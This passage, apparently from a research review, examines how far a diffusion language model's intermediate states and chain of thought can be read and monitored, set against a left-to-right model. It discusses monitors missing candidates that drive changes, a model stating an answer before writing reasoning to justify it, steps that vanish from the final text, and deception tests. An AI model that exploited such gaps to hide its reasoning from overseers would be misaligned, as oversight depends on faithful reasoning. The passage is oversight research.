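The remaining tokens could still have been meaningless to a reader. To check, the team had the model answer 800 prompts from real conversations with chatbots and compared the tokens in its vectors with its final text. A token counted as explained if it matched a final token at the same position or up to ten positions away, or if its embedding was close to that of such a token. With the 0.03 threshold, more than 85% of tokens counted as explained, even in the first steps. Keeping the top eight tokens instead left many more unexplained,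 particularly in late steps, when the model is nearly certain of one token and the other seven are mostly noise.

The vectors therefore seem to be mostly guesses about the coming text. The 85% figure may overstate this, because common tokens such as commas will often match something within ten positions by chance. The prompts were also ordinary requests, but hidden intermediate results are more likely on hard problems like those in the first test. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), the team's own summary, suggests that some unexplained tokens may belong to alternative wordings or to readable steps of reasoning.

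Other researchers later found that one token per position can be enough. With the standard sampler, cutting the vectors down this far often made the model repeat the same token without ever reaching an answer. They largely prevented this by allowing 96 steps, raising the temperature and lowering the entropy limit from 0.1 to 0.02, and the model then performed well. Google DeepMind reports that the unmodified model occasionally stutters in the same way and attributes this to the small number of steps. The loops were therefore probably caused by the sampling settings rather than by the loss of information the model needed. But doubling the number of steps also gives the model more chances to recompute what was removed, so the vectors may still matter at normal speed.

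### Calculating with second choices

The same researchers looked for tasks in which the model uses its less likely guesses. They asked it to write any letter from A to W, followed by the letter three places later. DiffusionGemma consistently chose G and J. Partway through a run, they raised the probability of H in the first position but left G as the most likely letter. One step later, the model's top guess for the second letter changed from J to K, which is three places after H. Someone who saw only the top guesses could not have explained the change.

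The researchers also raised the probability of several letters at once. The probabilities of the corresponding second letters all rose more often than chance would predict, so the model can apply the same calculation to several candidates in parallel. The researchers didn't detect this when the task involved multiplication or absolute values. A shift of three places may be a special case, because a model can represent the alphabet as a circle and rotate a mixture of letters as easily as a single one.

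The researchers had supplied the alternative letters in these experiments. They found a case without such interference by asking for a palindrome made of whole words. The canvas first read "All leaves fall when leaves fall all", which is not a palindrome. While it did, the probability of a correct answer, "All for one and one for all", rose from almost zero, and that phrase eventually replaced the first. Removing the second phrase's probability from the vectors partway through could prevent the switch.

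In both tasks, a person could recognise the alternatives in the vectors as letters or phrases, which is much less worrying than a code people can't read. But a monitor that saw only the top token at each position would have missed the candidate that caused the change. Even if one token per position is enough for the model to solve a problem, an overseer may therefore need more to understand how it did so.

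### Monitoring DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4

Engels and colleagues also tested how much information a monitor can get from the finished text. They gave the monitor each model's chain of thought and answer on the public part of the test suite by Guan and colleagues. The two models had similar scores.

However, the team could use only six of the 12 datasets. They dropped five because at least one model's behaviour didn't change enough in response to the prompt. They dropped another, which tests whether a model lies about having analysed a missing chart, because DiffusionGemma never lied and there was nothing for a monitor to detect. Of the six they used, four add a hint or an opinion to a question, and two test whether a monitor can find the theorem or physical principle that a solution needs. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence about how well a monitor would detect deception.

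DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter chains of thought in every test. Google DeepMind reports that its output averaged 4,001 tokens on seven capability benchmarks, compared with 7,207 for Gemma 4. A training stage that combined reinforcement learning with practice at finishing in fewer denoising steps had cut the length of its output nearly in half. Shorter reasoning is usually harder to monitor, so the shorter chains should have put DiffusionGemma at a disadvantage. Its reasoning might score better than Gemma 4's at equal length, but Engels and colleagues couldn't test this because developers can't set how long either model reasons.

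DiffusionGemma is also less capable than Gemma 4, scoring 69.1% against 88.3% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. More capable models often rely less on written steps, so a diffusion model as capable as Gemma 4 might be harder to monitor than DiffusionGemma.

An output of 4,001 tokens fills about 16 canvases, so a long chain of thought is mostly written left to right, regardless of the order within each canvas. This ordering may explain much of DiffusionGemma's similarity to Gemma 4. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning within a single canvas could be much harder to monitor, and they propose tests in which the model reasons in fewer than 256 tokens.

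### Writing order within a canvas

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, measured how closely DiffusionGemma follows reading order inside a canvas. In 600 outputs, they recorded the step at which the sampler first accepted each token and compared these steps with the tokens' positions. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 for strict left-to-right order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for strict right-to-left order. If no two tokens were first accepted at the same step, a value of 0.5 would mean that the sampler accepted the left token first in three quarters of all pairs.

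The average was 0.51 for grade-school mathematics, 0.43 and 0.60 for two sets of programming tasks, and −0.04 for JSON, a rigid data format. DiffusionGemma therefore partly follows reading order, perhaps because, like Dream, it began as a left-to-right model.

The record leaves out much of the order in which the sampler accepted tokens. On the mathematics problems, the sampler accepted about 25 tokens per step, and 28% of token pairs shared a step, so their order is unknown. It also took back accepted tokens, on average 7.5 times per output. A log of first acceptances can therefore place an answer at a step before it was final.

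### What a reader of the finished text misses

Engels and colleagues also followed individual outputs from step to step. They chose interesting ones, so these show what DiffusionGemma can do but not how often it does it.

The model often knows how long a reply will be before it knows what the reply will say. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it was almost certain after one step that all positions beyond 55 would be padding, which fills the unused end of a canvas. The final reply had 50 tokens. If pᵢ is the probability of padding at position i, the expected length is

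E[L] = Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

On a canvas of five positions with padding probabilities of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 1, this gives an estimate of 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0 = 2.9 tokens. When the team varied the number of sentences requested, the estimate closely tracked the real length after one step and was almost perfect two steps later. Researchers needed probes to find such estimates in left-to-right models. A reader of the finished reply can't tell that the model settled the length first, but misses little, because length is a matter of form and the prompt had largely determined it.

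In the second case, the team asked how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800 and told the model to state its answer before its reasoning. At step 3, its guesses were split roughly evenly between a reply with a two-digit answer, most likely 12, and one with a one-digit answer, which moved all the later words one position to the left. At step 4, the model favoured 9. It then filled in its reasoning, including the square roots of the two limits, and by step 7 it had changed the answer to 8.

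Engels and colleagues treat 9 as an error. There are nine squares from 20² = 400 to 28² = 784, or eight if 400 is excluded, so the model may have changed how it read "between" instead of correcting a miscalculation. Either way, the order of events suggests that the working influenced the answer, although only an intervention could confirm this.

The finished reply would give a reader the opposite impression, because it states the answer first and then appears to justify it. The reverse happened in LLaDA's reply about the glasses, where the working appeared first on the page but was produced last.

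Google DeepMind describes a similar case in which DiffusionGemma and the left-to-right model Gemma 4 both had to solve 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and give the answer first. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the calculation and then corrected itself to −25. DiffusionGemma also started with −1, but changed it to −15 and then to −25 before the canvas was finished. DiffusionGemma's reply is cleaner, but Gemma 4's is more informative for an overseer because it shows that the first guess was wrong and that the written steps led to the correction.

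DiffusionGemma doesn't always correct itself. Engels and colleagues saw it commit to wrong answers before the reasoning had settled, often when a correction would have shifted the rest of the text. They suspect the model can revise an answer only while it is still uncertain about it.

When writing code, the model often fills in the core of a program before the variables and comments that appear above it. In one case, it wrote the function's name, then the main loop, and then the variables and comments. The finished program still shows the method, but a reader might think the model used a comment above the loop to plan it, when the model wrote the comment afterwards.

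The finished text hides the most in the last case. The model had to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, but replace any 3 in the units place with "Gold". For example, the Fibonacci numbers 5, 8, 13, 21 would become 5, 8, 1Gold, 21, although the model needs the 13 to calculate the 21. DiffusionGemma sometimes solved the task by writing the 3 first, calculating the following numbers from it and then replacing it with "Gold". At other times, "Gold" remained its second or third choice and never replaced the digit.

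The 3 was a necessary step in the calculation, but it doesn't appear in the final text. This is harmless here because the prompt explains the substitution and a reader can easily reverse it. The same process could remove an intermediate step that a reader couldn't reconstruct, such as a hint the model relied on before writing a different justification. The audit found no example of this. To catch it, a monitor would need access to the canvas at each step, not just the final text.

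The squares and the "Gold" task show why readable states aren't enough. Even when every guess is visible, an observer has to work out which tokens influenced which others, and up to 256 of them can change at once. Engels and colleagues conclude that DiffusionGemma is less algorithmically transparent than comparable left-to-right models, meaning that the process linking its states is harder to reconstruct. Google DeepMind's technical report cites their audit as evidence that the vectors preserve the model's "algorithmic transparency", but the tests on the vectors support only variable transparency, which is about whether the states themselves are readable.

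Engels and colleagues do not determine how often DiffusionGemma settles on an answer and then writes reasoning to justify it. The later test with random tokens suggests that this is more common on easy problems, but doesn't give a rate.

### Whether the vectors will stay readable

Redwood Research is less optimistic about such designs. Sheffield and colleagues think the work on DiffusionGemma's vectors is worthwhile, but they doubt that such methods can replace a written chain of thought, and they predict that the methods will work less well as models grow. They also expect large amounts of reinforcement learning to widen the gap in legibility between diffusion models and left-to-right models.

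These are predictions. The audit is evidence against any claim that DiffusionGemma's vectors are unreadable now, but Redwood's objection is mainly about what further training would do, which the audit can't show.

In the follow-up research, probes trained to recognise 56 concepts in Gemma 4's activations mostly worked on DiffusionGemma too, and so did steering directions. Tools developed for left-to-right models may therefore remain useful for diffusion models converted from them, but the activations of a diffusion model trained from scratch might be organised differently.

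Engels and colleagues share several of Redwood's concerns. They warn that their results depend heavily on DiffusionGemma's design, which builds each vector from token embeddings and so ties it to the vocabulary. A model that passed on its raw activations would not have this tie. They also warn that extensive reinforcement learning based only on outcomes could make the vectors more opaque, because it would reward whatever helped the model reach correct answers, even if people couldn't read it.

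DiffusionGemma went through reinforcement learning, but its entire conversion used less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4's training. The reinforcement learning stage also rewarded speed, which pushed the model to concentrate its probability on fewer tokens. This may have made the vectors easier to reduce to a few candidates. A developer who rewarded only correct answers might get a model that keeps more alternatives open for longer.

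Calling the vectors interpretable could also lead an overseer to trust a state that contains hidden or deceptive reasoning. Reading them takes work too, since a 4,000-token output generated in 12 steps involves about 48,000 top guesses, even counting only one per position at each step. Engels and colleagues did not test whether giving these guesses to a monitor improves its performance.

They also expect that future diffusion models may use much larger canvases. With 4,000 positions, a single canvas could hold a typical DiffusionGemma chain of thought and its answer. The model could then revise the beginning of its reasoning after reaching a conclusion, which the boundaries between canvases now prevent.
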